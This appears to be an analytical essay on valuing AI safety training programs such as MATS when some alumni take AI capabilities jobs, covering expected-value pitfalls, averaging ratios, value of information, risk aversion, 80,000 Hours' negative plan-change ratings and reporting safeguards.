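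Q is good on average and has a 25% chance of doing net harm. An evaluator who uses only the most likely weight, 0.1, would value Q at 19.2 and miss both facts. The average weight is almost 12 times the most likely weight because of the scenario in which w is 5. HM Treasury lets officials use either the most likely value or the expected value as their central estimate, but for a program like Q only the expected value accounts for the bad scenario.

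If the funder doubts the 25% chance that w is 5, the evaluator can calculate the chance at which the decision would change, keeping the probabilities of the other two scenarios in the same ratio. As the chance rises, Q's expected value falls below 15, the value of the next-best grant, at about 14%, and reaches zero at about 51%. A funder who can't say whether the chance is 20% or 40% doesn't need to settle the question, because Q is worth less than the next-best grant either way.

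### Averaging the cost per career

Many funders would rather know the cost of a safety career than the number of careers per $1 million. The two are equivalent for a single scenario, but not after averaging across several. In the three scenarios, Q costs about $83,000, $104,000 and −$100,000 per net safety career. The probability-weighted average is about $48,000. The same method gives about $88,000 for R and $124,000 for P, so Q looks like the cheapest program by far.

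The mistake is that Q's harm makes its average cost per career look lower. A negative cost per career could mean that a program saves money or that it does harm, and for the same spending, less harm puts the figure further below zero. If Q's net value in the last scenario were −1 instead of −20, its cost per career would be −$2 million instead of −$100,000. The right calculation divides the cost by the expected net value, which gives about $189,000 for Q, $113,000 for P and $77,000 for R.

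Health economists have faced the same problem. *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty* (Stinnett and Paltiel, 1997) showed that the ratio of the averages, rather than the average of the ratios, follows from the theory behind cost-effectiveness analysis. *Net Health Benefits* argues against using the ratio when analyzing uncertainty, partly because confidence intervals around it are inappropriate in many situations. In a net-benefit calculation, the analyst converts the cost into the health it could have bought elsewhere and subtracts that from the health gained. For the three programs, subtracting the 15 safety careers that the next-best grant would produce leaves about 2.7 for P, −4.4 for Q and 10.9 for R.

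The mistake of averaging ratios also affects real valuations in which no outcome is negative. *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (2022) looked at about $200 million of grants by the funder now called Coefficient Giving. It first estimated that systemic reform cost an average of $76,000 per year of healthy life gained. Commenters pointed out that this was an average of ratios, and that dividing the average cost by the average benefit gave $8,160. The same correction lowered the cost of one especially promising kind of reform from about $5,000 to $837, and that of cash transfers to poor households, used for comparison, from $900 to $690. Cash transfers were still better, but by a factor of about 1.2 instead of more than 5.

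Dividing by the average works here because each program costs exactly $2 million. If the cost is uncertain, the right average depends on what the funder commits to. Suppose a training place is equally likely to cost $10,000 or $30,000. A funder who promises to pay for four places, whatever the price, expects to spend $20,000 on each. A funder who gives a fixed $60,000 will buy either six places or two, for an expected four places at $15,000 each.

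### When the value of a safety career varies too

The three scenarios all use the same value for the good a safety career does, which is often wrong. Someone who believes safety research achieves little will value a safety career less, and this makes w larger.

Let v be the value of a safety career and h the harm done by a capabilities career, so that w = h/v. Both need a fixed unit, such as a 0.0001 percentage point change in the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the first, safety research works well and capabilities careers do little harm. In the second, safety research barely helps and capabilities careers do more harm.

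| | First world | Second world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a safety career (v) | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Harm of a capabilities career (h) | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Capabilities weight (h/v) | 0.1 | 5 | 2.55 |
| Q in units of good (20v − 8h) | 192 | −20 | 86 |
| Q in safety careers (20 − 8w) | 19.2 | −20 | −0.4 |

An evaluator who averages the two weights gets 2.55, which makes Q look slightly harmful, with a net value of 20 − 8 × 2.55, or −0.4 safety careers. Averaging the harm and the value separately before dividing gives a weight of 3/5.5, or about 0.55, and a net value of about 15.6 safety careers.

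The second answer is right for a funder who wants to reduce the expected chance of a catastrophe. Q removes 192 units of risk in one world and adds 20 in the other, so on average it removes 86 units. An average safety career removes 5.5 units, so Q is worth about 15.6 careers (86/5.5). The first method wrongly gives a small net loss because it weighs a gain of 19.2 careers against a loss of 20 as if every career were worth the same, when each career in the gain is worth 10 units and each one in the loss is worth 1.

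The error can also overstate Q's value. Measured in capabilities careers avoided, Q is worth 192 in the first world and −4 in the second, which average to 94. The correct figure in that unit is 86/3, or about 29. The same program can therefore look slightly harmful or extremely good to an evaluator whose beliefs about the world haven't changed, depending on which career the evaluator divides by.

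Philosophers know a version of this mistake as the two-envelope paradox. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. If yours contains x, the other is equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, so it seems to be worth 1.25x on average and you should switch. But by the same argument, you should then switch back. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, concludes that in one version of the argument, 1.25 is a correct average of the ratio between the envelopes, and the error is to base the decision on it. The decision should depend on the ratio of their expected amounts. If the envelopes contain $50 and $100, each is worth $75 on average, and there is no reason to switch because you are equally likely to gain $50 or lose $50.

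Ackermans also proves that dividing by a varying unit is harmless under certain conditions, mainly that the unit has the same expected value in every scenario. The three-scenario calculation meets this condition because it holds the value of a safety career fixed. If that value varies, the evaluator can still use w but must weight each scenario by its probability times v. In the two worlds, that gives (0.5 × 10 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 × 5) / 5.5, which is 0.55 again.

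So the evaluator has to record why w is high in a scenario. If w is 5 because lost time is very dangerous, v can stay the same, and Q's expected value of 10.6 is right. If w is 5 partly because safety careers do only half as much good in that scenario as in the other two, the average weight falls from 1.175 to about 0.63, and Q is worth about 15 safety careers.

A common unit is harder to find when people disagree about values rather than facts. One person may count only the people alive today, while another also counts everyone who could live in the future. Neither view includes a way to convert its values into the other's, so an average of the two depends on a common unit that somebody chose. It seems better to publish a separate result for each view.

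### Which input to research first

Now suppose the funder can't see the comparison groups, and a fourth program has the same cost and alumni as the others, but nobody knows which of them it resembles. Without the program, 8, 2 or 15 of its alumni might have worked in capabilities, and 35, 50 or 65 in safety, with each figure equally likely. The three scenarios for w keep their probabilities, and all these uncertainties are independent. On average the program is worth about 18 safety careers, so the funder would choose it over the next-best grant, which is worth 15.

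Further research helps only if it could change that choice. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to measure this with the "expected value of partial perfect information". This is how much better the decision would be, on average, if the decision-maker knew one input exactly. For example, if the funder learned that 65 alumni would have done safety work anyway, the program would add only 5 safety careers and be worth about 3 overall. The funder would then gain 12 by switching to the next-best grant. There is a one-in-three chance of this, so learning this input is worth about 4 safety careers.

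| What the funder learns exactly | Expected gain in safety careers |
|---|---|
| The capabilities weight | 0.8 |
| Capabilities careers without the program | 1.5 |
| Safety careers without the program | 4.0 |
| Both kinds of career without the program | 4.5 |
| All three inputs | 6.1 |

On these assumptions, the number of alumni who would have done safety work anyway is the input most worth researching. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would measure the program's effect on both safety and capabilities careers. The next-best grant costs about $133,000 per safety career, so the 4.5 careers are worth about $600,000. The funder should pay no more than that for the comparison if it informs only this decision, and less for a real study, which would have a margin of error.

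The value of learning w changes once the funder has made the comparison. If the program turns out to be just like Q, learning w is worth about 4.4 safety careers, because Q beats the next-best grant in two of the three scenarios and does harm in the third. If the program is like P, learning w is worth 1.25 safety careers. If it is like R, learning w is worth nothing, because R beats the next-best grant in every scenario.

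A simple sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time and records how far the result moves, would miss this. Changing w from −0.5 to 5 moves R's value by 27.5 safety careers and P's by only 11, which makes w look more important for R, but the funder would not reject R at any of these values. According to *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating*, the value of learning an input depends on how uncertain the input is, how strongly it affects the net benefit, and how uncertain the decision is. Jackson and colleagues also point out that fixing the other inputs at single best guesses ignores the uncertainty about them, and they recommend averaging over that uncertainty instead.

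A better estimate of w applies to every grant in the funder's portfolio, an advantage that the table leaves out. A comparison group is informative about only one program, or perhaps a few similar ones. With 20 decisions like this one, learning w would be worth about 17 safety careers in total. It is also much harder to learn, since nobody can run a study to find out whether a year's delay would prevent a catastrophe. Comparison groups still look like the better place to start, because the data mostly exist already.

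### Weighing the chance of harm

By expected value, R comes first, then P, then Q, with no grant in last place. A funder who particularly dislikes doing harm might put Q below no grant. One way to express this is to multiply any net harm by a factor k before averaging. Q's expected value then becomes:

0.25 × 24 + 0.5 × 19.2 − 0.25 × 20k = 15.6 − 5k

This is negative if k is above about 3.1, so a funder who thinks doing harm is four times as bad as failing to do an equal amount of good should reject Q even if the money has no other use. P and R do no net harm in any scenario, so k doesn't affect them.

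The better version of Q, which adds 30 safety careers, has an expected value of 20.6, against 17.65 for P. But if w is 5, it does as much harm as 10 safety careers do good. A funder with a k above about 2.2 would prefer P. HM Treasury notes that a high-reward, high-risk option may not be the best value if decision-makers are particularly averse to risk.

The probability of success alone is a poor guide. P and the original Q each have a 75% chance of beating the next-best grant, but in the bad scenario P falls short of that grant by 5 safety careers and Q by 35.

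Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes three attitudes that funders often confuse: wanting to avoid the worst states of the world, wanting to avoid wasting one's own money or doing harm oneself (difference-making risk aversion), and not wanting to act on probabilities one doesn't trust. In its models, even a little difference-making risk aversion made the riskier projects for reducing existential risk worse than doing nothing, although they had higher expected values than the safer projects.

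A serious objection to difference-making risk aversion is that it can violate stochastic dominance, as *On the desire to make a difference* shows (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2024). Under this principle, you shouldn't choose an option if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the world will be worth 100 or 50 without any grant. Grant A adds 10 either way, so the world ends up worth 110 or 60. Grant B subtracts 40 from the good world and adds 61 to the bad one, for a result of 60 or 111. B is better for the world, because it has the same worst outcome and a slightly better best one. But B does harm half the time, so a funder who is averse to doing harm may choose A.

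Greaves and colleagues also show that such preferences can be collectively self-defeating. For example, if a thousand funders each turn down an independent gamble that is good on average, each avoids a real chance of doing harm, but together they give up an almost certain gain. This example is less relevant to programs like Q, which are not independent gambles because they would all do harm if w is 5.

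Because the programs share w, the funder can offset the risk by combining different programs. Q and R together are worth 40 − 3w, which is 25 safety careers even if w is 5. A funder who judges each grant separately may reject Q because it could do harm, while one who judges the whole portfolio would find no chance of net harm in funding both. Q has the same effect either way, which is a good reason to apply any aversion to harm to the whole portfolio, though Q still has to beat the next-best use of its $2 million.

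Someone can also reject Q out of concern for the world rather than for their own record. If a catastrophe is most likely in the scenario where w is 5, Q does harm when the world is in the most danger, and R does the most good there. A funder who gives extra weight to the worst states of the world would move further towards R and away from Q. This reason avoids the problem in the coin-toss example, where B did harm in the good world and helped in the bad one.

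Whatever the reason for the aversion, the funder should put a number on it. Rethink Priorities has launched a fund that considers attitudes to risk when dividing donations between causes. Its questionnaire contrasts funding whatever does the most good on average, even if it may do harm, with seeking impact while avoiding harm and bets that are very unlikely to succeed. In a discussion of the questionnaire, one commenter complained that the scale's units were unclear. A multiplier like k has a clear meaning, and readers who disagree with its value can substitute their own.

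## Whether published counts should carry negative weights

A program that reports on its own alumni has to decide how much of the net value calculation to do for its readers. Suppose it has good evidence that it added 30 safety careers and 6 capabilities careers. It could report these numbers in four ways.

| Format | What readers would see |
|---|---|
| Leave capabilities careers out | 30 added safety careers |
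| Give them their own column | 30 added safety careers, 6 added capabilities careers |
| Subtract them at a stated weight | A net value of 29.4 safety careers, at a w of 0.1 |
| Give a range | A net value of 29.9 at a w of 0.01, 29.4 at 0.1, 24 at 1 and 0 at 5 |

The first format is enough for an employer who wants to know where to recruit safety researchers, but it is no use to a funder who thinks capabilities careers do harm, because a program with 60 alumni in such careers would look the same.

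A separate column suits funders who want to apply their own weight. MATS came close to this in 2024 by listing its capabilities alumni separately. But readers who see a 6 next to a 30 may assume that the harm cancels a fifth of the benefit, which is true only if w is 1.

Subtracting capabilities careers from safety careers at a stated weight, w, gives a single number, which helps a funder who has to rank dozens of grants. But very different programs can get the same score. At a w of 0.1, a program that added 30 safety careers and 6 capabilities careers scores 29.4, and so does one that added 34 safety careers and 46 capabilities careers. Someone who thinks w is 1 would value the first program at 24 and the second at −12, but couldn't work that out from the scores.

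A range works best for a large grant, or for a board whose members disagree about w. It takes longer to read, and a program can choose one that makes it look better. If this program's range stopped at w = 0.2, its lowest value would be 28.8.

Most programs know how many alumni hold each kind of job, but not how many hold it because of the program. They should therefore publish separate counts for safety and capabilities jobs, and leave subtracting one from the other to someone with a comparison group.

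### How 80,000 Hours rated career changes

The best-known attempt to put negative numbers on careers comes from 80,000 Hours, which called the career changes it caused "plan changes". Its early metric could not record harm, because its *New definition of a significant plan change* (2015) counted a change only if the person thought it increased their lifetime impact.

By 2018, 80,000 Hours was rating each plan change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, according to how much difference it expected its help to make, and adding up the points. A typical 100 was someone who moved into a promising position in a priority field, such as AI strategy research at OpenAI, largely because of 80,000 Hours.

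80,000 Hours could also give negative ratings, and it first formally recorded any in 2018. It gave four ratings of −1 and one of −10, compared with about 2,140 positive ratings since 2013. The negative ratings subtracted 14 points from a total of about 6,000, or roughly 0.2%.

80,000 Hours withheld the details of the five cases because readers might have identified the people, so outsiders can't tell whether any involved AI capabilities. A negative rating covered anyone whom 80,000 Hours had caused to do less good, even if they were doing no harm, so a safety researcher who left for a harmless job in another field could have received one.

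80,000 Hours added negative ratings because of a concern similar to the one about capabilities alumni. It worried that bringing more people into a field could damage the field, especially if the newcomers had worse judgment than the people already there. It doubted that the ratings fully captured this harm, since a field can suffer even when each new person seems to be an asset. It also thought it had probably missed many individual cases, so it added questions to its user survey about ways it had made people's careers worse.

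80,000 Hours dropped the points system for reasons other than its negative ratings. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Coefficient Giving, contacted some of the people behind the top-rated changes and asked in more detail what they would have done otherwise. Some gave 80,000 Hours much less credit than it had claimed, and she estimated that it had overstated its impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, five changes that it had rated 100 or more failed its new standard. The ratings had also been inconsistent, and many donors hadn't found them useful.

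The organization built two replacements, a detailed investigation of the most valuable changes and a quicker system based on fixed criteria. Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, reported 11 net new top changes for 2020. Staff had added 12 and removed one that no longer met the criteria, so the subtraction corrected an overcount and did not represent harm. In its 2022 user survey, 80,000 Hours found 266 criteria-based changes among 1,021 people who said it had increased their impact. That group excluded anyone who thought it had reduced their impact.

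The 80,000 Hours (2025) review of 2023 to mid-2025 tracks measures such as engagement hours, advising calls and the 142 people known to have found an opportunity through the organization's job board in 2024. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that keeping the review short had made it more positive, partly because problems are harder to write about clearly. Harms can drop out of a report for this ordinary reason, without anyone hiding them.

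The case closest to a capabilities career was in biology. Before 2019, an 80,000 Hours adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some research. The person they advised published it to help their career, and later regretted this because the research might help someone develop dangerous technologies. 80,000 Hours disclosed the case in its review of 2021–22, so it probably wasn't among the five negative ratings. A funder would learn more about what went wrong from a written account like this than from a −10.

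### Subtracting harms in charity evaluation

GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, applied a fixed deduction for harm in its model of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. It reduced the amount transferred by 5% to allow for bad effects on people who didn't receive the money.

A critic asked why GiveWell hadn't made the same deduction for New Incentives, which pays families to vaccinate their children. GiveWell replied that it hadn't studied the question in depth, but thought the deduction wasn't appropriate for payments totaling only about $11 per child. So even a simple deduction needs a rule about where it applies.

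GiveWell also makes smaller adjustments for effects it leaves out of its main models. It makes a rough guess at the size of each effect, ranks the effect on three criteria, and uses the rankings to weight the guess. Joshi, of the charity analysis group SoGive, objected that this implicitly starts by assuming each effect is zero. That assumption penalizes uncertain benefits, as GiveWell intends, but it also gives a charity a better score when the evidence about its harms is poor.

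The same thing can happen with capabilities careers. Suppose an evaluator's average estimate is that a program's capabilities careers cancel 10 safety careers, but the evaluator enters 5 because the evidence is weak. The program's net count is then 5 careers higher because nobody has studied the harm well. If 10 is the evaluator's average after considering the evidence, they should enter 10, however uncertain they are.

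This matters more when a funder chooses among many programs, because the one that looks best is often one whose estimate is too high. Economists call this the optimizer's curse. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* describes its main defense as adjusting important inputs skeptically, such as the measured effect of vitamin A supplements. A funder who is skeptical of the benefits but lets the harms default to zero is only partly protected.

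GiveWell had an easier problem, though, because its 5% was in the same unit as the benefit and it didn't have to settle a dispute about whether the effect was harmful.

### What a negative weight would encourage

A program judged only on safety placements has no reason to care whether its other alumni become accountants or pretraining engineers. Suppose it has one place left and two applicants, neither of whom would otherwise work in AI. The first has a 60% chance of going into safety and a 30% chance of going into capabilities. The second has a 55% chance of safety and a 5% chance of capabilities. If only safety placements count, the program should take the first. If each safety placement adds 1 to the program's score and each capabilities placement subtracts w, the second is the better choice when w is above 0.2.

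That is the highest published guess, so a weight of 0.1 wouldn't change this decision. Small weights affect only close decisions. They also add little reason to stay in touch with alumni on capabilities teams, because with a weight of 0.1, helping one move to safety would raise the program's score by 1.1 instead of 1.

The benefit to funders is probably larger, since they would see how many alumni went on to capabilities work before renewing a grant. In an online discussion, *Agrippa's Shortform*, Agrippa asked how many people in the effective altruism community take capabilities jobs for the experience and how many later reach safety work. Nobody in the discussion had figures, but a separate column, updated each year, would provide some.

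The obvious objection to a negative weight is that people disagree about how large it should be, and even about whether it should be negative. MATS relies on mentors who work at frontier companies, and with a negative weight, some of them would be helping to run a program that officially scored their colleagues' jobs as harmful.

Another objection is that programs would relabel capabilities jobs as safety jobs. If the program with 30 safety careers and 6 capabilities careers moved three post-training jobs into the safety column, its net value at a w of 0.1 would rise from 29.4 to 32.7. Of that 3.3 increase, 3 comes from counting more safety jobs and 0.3 from avoiding the penalty, so a program that reports only safety placements already has most of the incentive to relabel. At a w of 5, avoiding the penalty would account for most of the increase.

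Losing touch with people is harder to prevent. An alumnus the program can't find usually counts as zero, so its score improves by w whenever it fails to trace someone on a capabilities team. The same thing happens when alumni don't reply to its survey. Suppose 10 alumni do capabilities work and 8 of them answer. If the new scoring discourages 4 of the 8 from answering, the reported number falls from 8 to 4 even though nobody has changed jobs.

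Negative weights might also alienate alumni. Agrippa wanted people who do capabilities work to lose status in the community and thought there was a strong case for ostracizing them. Some people replied that this would push capabilities workers further from safety work, and that capabilities jobs were still a good way to learn skills that safety work needs. A negative weight would be used to score a program, but an engineer who reads that they count as −0.1 might still take it as a punishment.

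These problems mostly arise when the program collects the answers, sorts the jobs and gets the score. So a program's own count should have a separate column without a weight, and the funder should apply the weight in its valuation. The funder would need some safeguards:

- Someone outside the program sorts the jobs, using a rule written beforehand. Standards can drift even when nobody is trying to mislead. 80,000 Hours thought it had become stricter in 2018 about what deserved a 10, and had undercounted those changes by about 20%.
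- The funder fixes w before the cohort starts and uses the same value for every program it supports. If it later changes its mind, it recalculates the old results too.
- Untraced alumni don't count as zero. If a program traces 80 of its 100 alumni and finds 8 in capabilities, the evaluator could assume that 20% of the missing 20 do the same work, which adds 4. The program then gains by finding them, unless more than a fifth of them really do work on capabilities.
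- The report includes how hard anyone looked. Changes rated 1 at 80,000 Hours fell from 632 in 2017 to 487 in 2018. It thought this was mainly because it had put less effort into tracking them, and only 3,909 people had filled in its impact survey, down from 6,680. A program that looks less hard for harms will find fewer of those as well.
- Alumni give their answers in confidence to someone who has no say over their funding or references. MATS already separates the staff who support its fellows from the people who evaluate them, so that fellows can raise problems they wouldn't take to a mentor.
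- Programs with very few capabilities alumni pool several cohorts before publishing job descriptions, so that readers can't easily work out who is who.

### What a program can change

Reporting helps only if someone acts on it. In 2023 MATS described several measures meant to keep its program from contributing to capabilities work, but it did not report testing whether any of them affects the jobs participants later take.

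| Measure | What MATS did in 2023 | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for motivation | Asked demanding questions about AI safety and advertised mainly in safety circles | Compare the later jobs of fellows with high and low ratings for commitment |
| Stipends below industry pay | Paid much less than an industry internship, but much more than comparable academic salaries | Compare cohorts before and after a change in the stipend |
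| Required reading | Expected knowledge equal to an introductory AI safety course | Waive the requirement for a random half of otherwise qualified applicants |
| Placement support | Offered a four-month extension and one-to-one help with research plans and obstacles | Offer job-search grants at random to fellows still looking for work |
| Workshop before joining an AI company | Didn't list one | Invite a random half of the fellows who have offers |

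MATS could test part of its selection without running an experiment. For its summer 2023 program, it also advertised on Twitter and through a popular YouTube channel about AI safety, and expected the average applicant to be somewhat weaker as a result. Its interest form asked people how they had heard about the program, and 381 answered. If MATS kept the answers, it could check whether fellows who heard about the program through safety circles were less likely to end up working on capabilities.

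Low stipends are a weaker filter against people who care only about pay than they seem. Suppose a fellow gives up $15,000 to attend, and the program raises their chance of a job that pays an extra $300,000 a year by 5 percentage points. Their expected gain from the first year of that job is $15,000, so they break even. Someone who cares only about pay could accept the stipend as an investment, while someone who cares about safety but has a family to support might have to turn it down.

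Required reading has a similar limit. It keeps out people who won't learn the arguments, but someone can know them well and still want to work on pretraining. Requiring it takes little effort, though, and fellows need the background for their research anyway.

Placement support looks more promising, because it helps people when they are choosing a job. For a researcher who costs $80,000 a year, three extra months of job-hunting would cost a program $20,000. If this support kept one in five recipients in safety work, each career kept would cost $100,000, which a funder could compare with the cost of training someone new. The one-in-five figure is invented, so a small trial would be worth running before anyone relied on it.

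A workshop for people about to join an AI company could cover how to raise concerns, what legal protection whistleblowers have, and when to leave. Agrippa described a venture group whose members promise in advance to give away any after-tax profit above $2 million. An alumnus who joins a capabilities team to learn could make a similar commitment by writing down a date and conditions for leaving, and the program could email them when the date arrives. The workshop could make it look as if the program approves of such jobs. Few fellows in any one cohort take them, so several programs would have to test the workshop together to learn much from it.

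Oliver Habryka's test asks where a program sends people and what the incentives there reward, so it applies to the program as a whole. Organizers can apply it by looking at who their mentors work for, which teams recruit at their events and which alumni appear on their website. If the featured success stories are mostly people at frontier companies, fellows will notice, regardless of what the program had them read.

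Job boards steer people too. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that the board includes some junior roles because they build skills, as well as roles that do good directly. A critic of an earlier version polled people on Twitter, and 55% of the 140 voters hadn't known that the board mixed the two and thought it mattered. 80,000 Hours then made changes that mostly satisfied the critic, but in August 2026 the critic wrote that the board had become misleading again. A program that recommends a capabilities job for the experience should at least tell people that's the reason.

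Habryka's test doesn't settle every case. A safety team inside a frontier company does work he might approve of, but he distrusts the company's incentives. Epoch AI's staff had good reasons to be accurate, and three of them still founded Mechanize. But he has said he would register predictions about which kinds of field-building will turn out well, so a funder could ask him for them and compare them with career data a few years later.

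### A checklist for someone else's valuation

1. How many alumni are missing from the count, and what did the evaluator assume about them?
2. Who sorted the jobs, and did they write the rule before they saw the list?
3. Do the figures show jobs that alumni hold or careers that the program added? The answer should be the same for safety and capabilities.
4. Did the evaluator adjust both kinds of job for the people who would have filled them otherwise?
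5. Who chose w, and had they already seen the results?
6. At what weight would you make a different decision, and how likely is it that the true weight is on the other side?
7. Has the evaluator treated a harm as zero because it was hard to measure?
8. If the valuation includes founders, does it draw the same boundary for credit and blame?
9. Does the evaluator, or whoever paid for the work, stand to gain from the answer?
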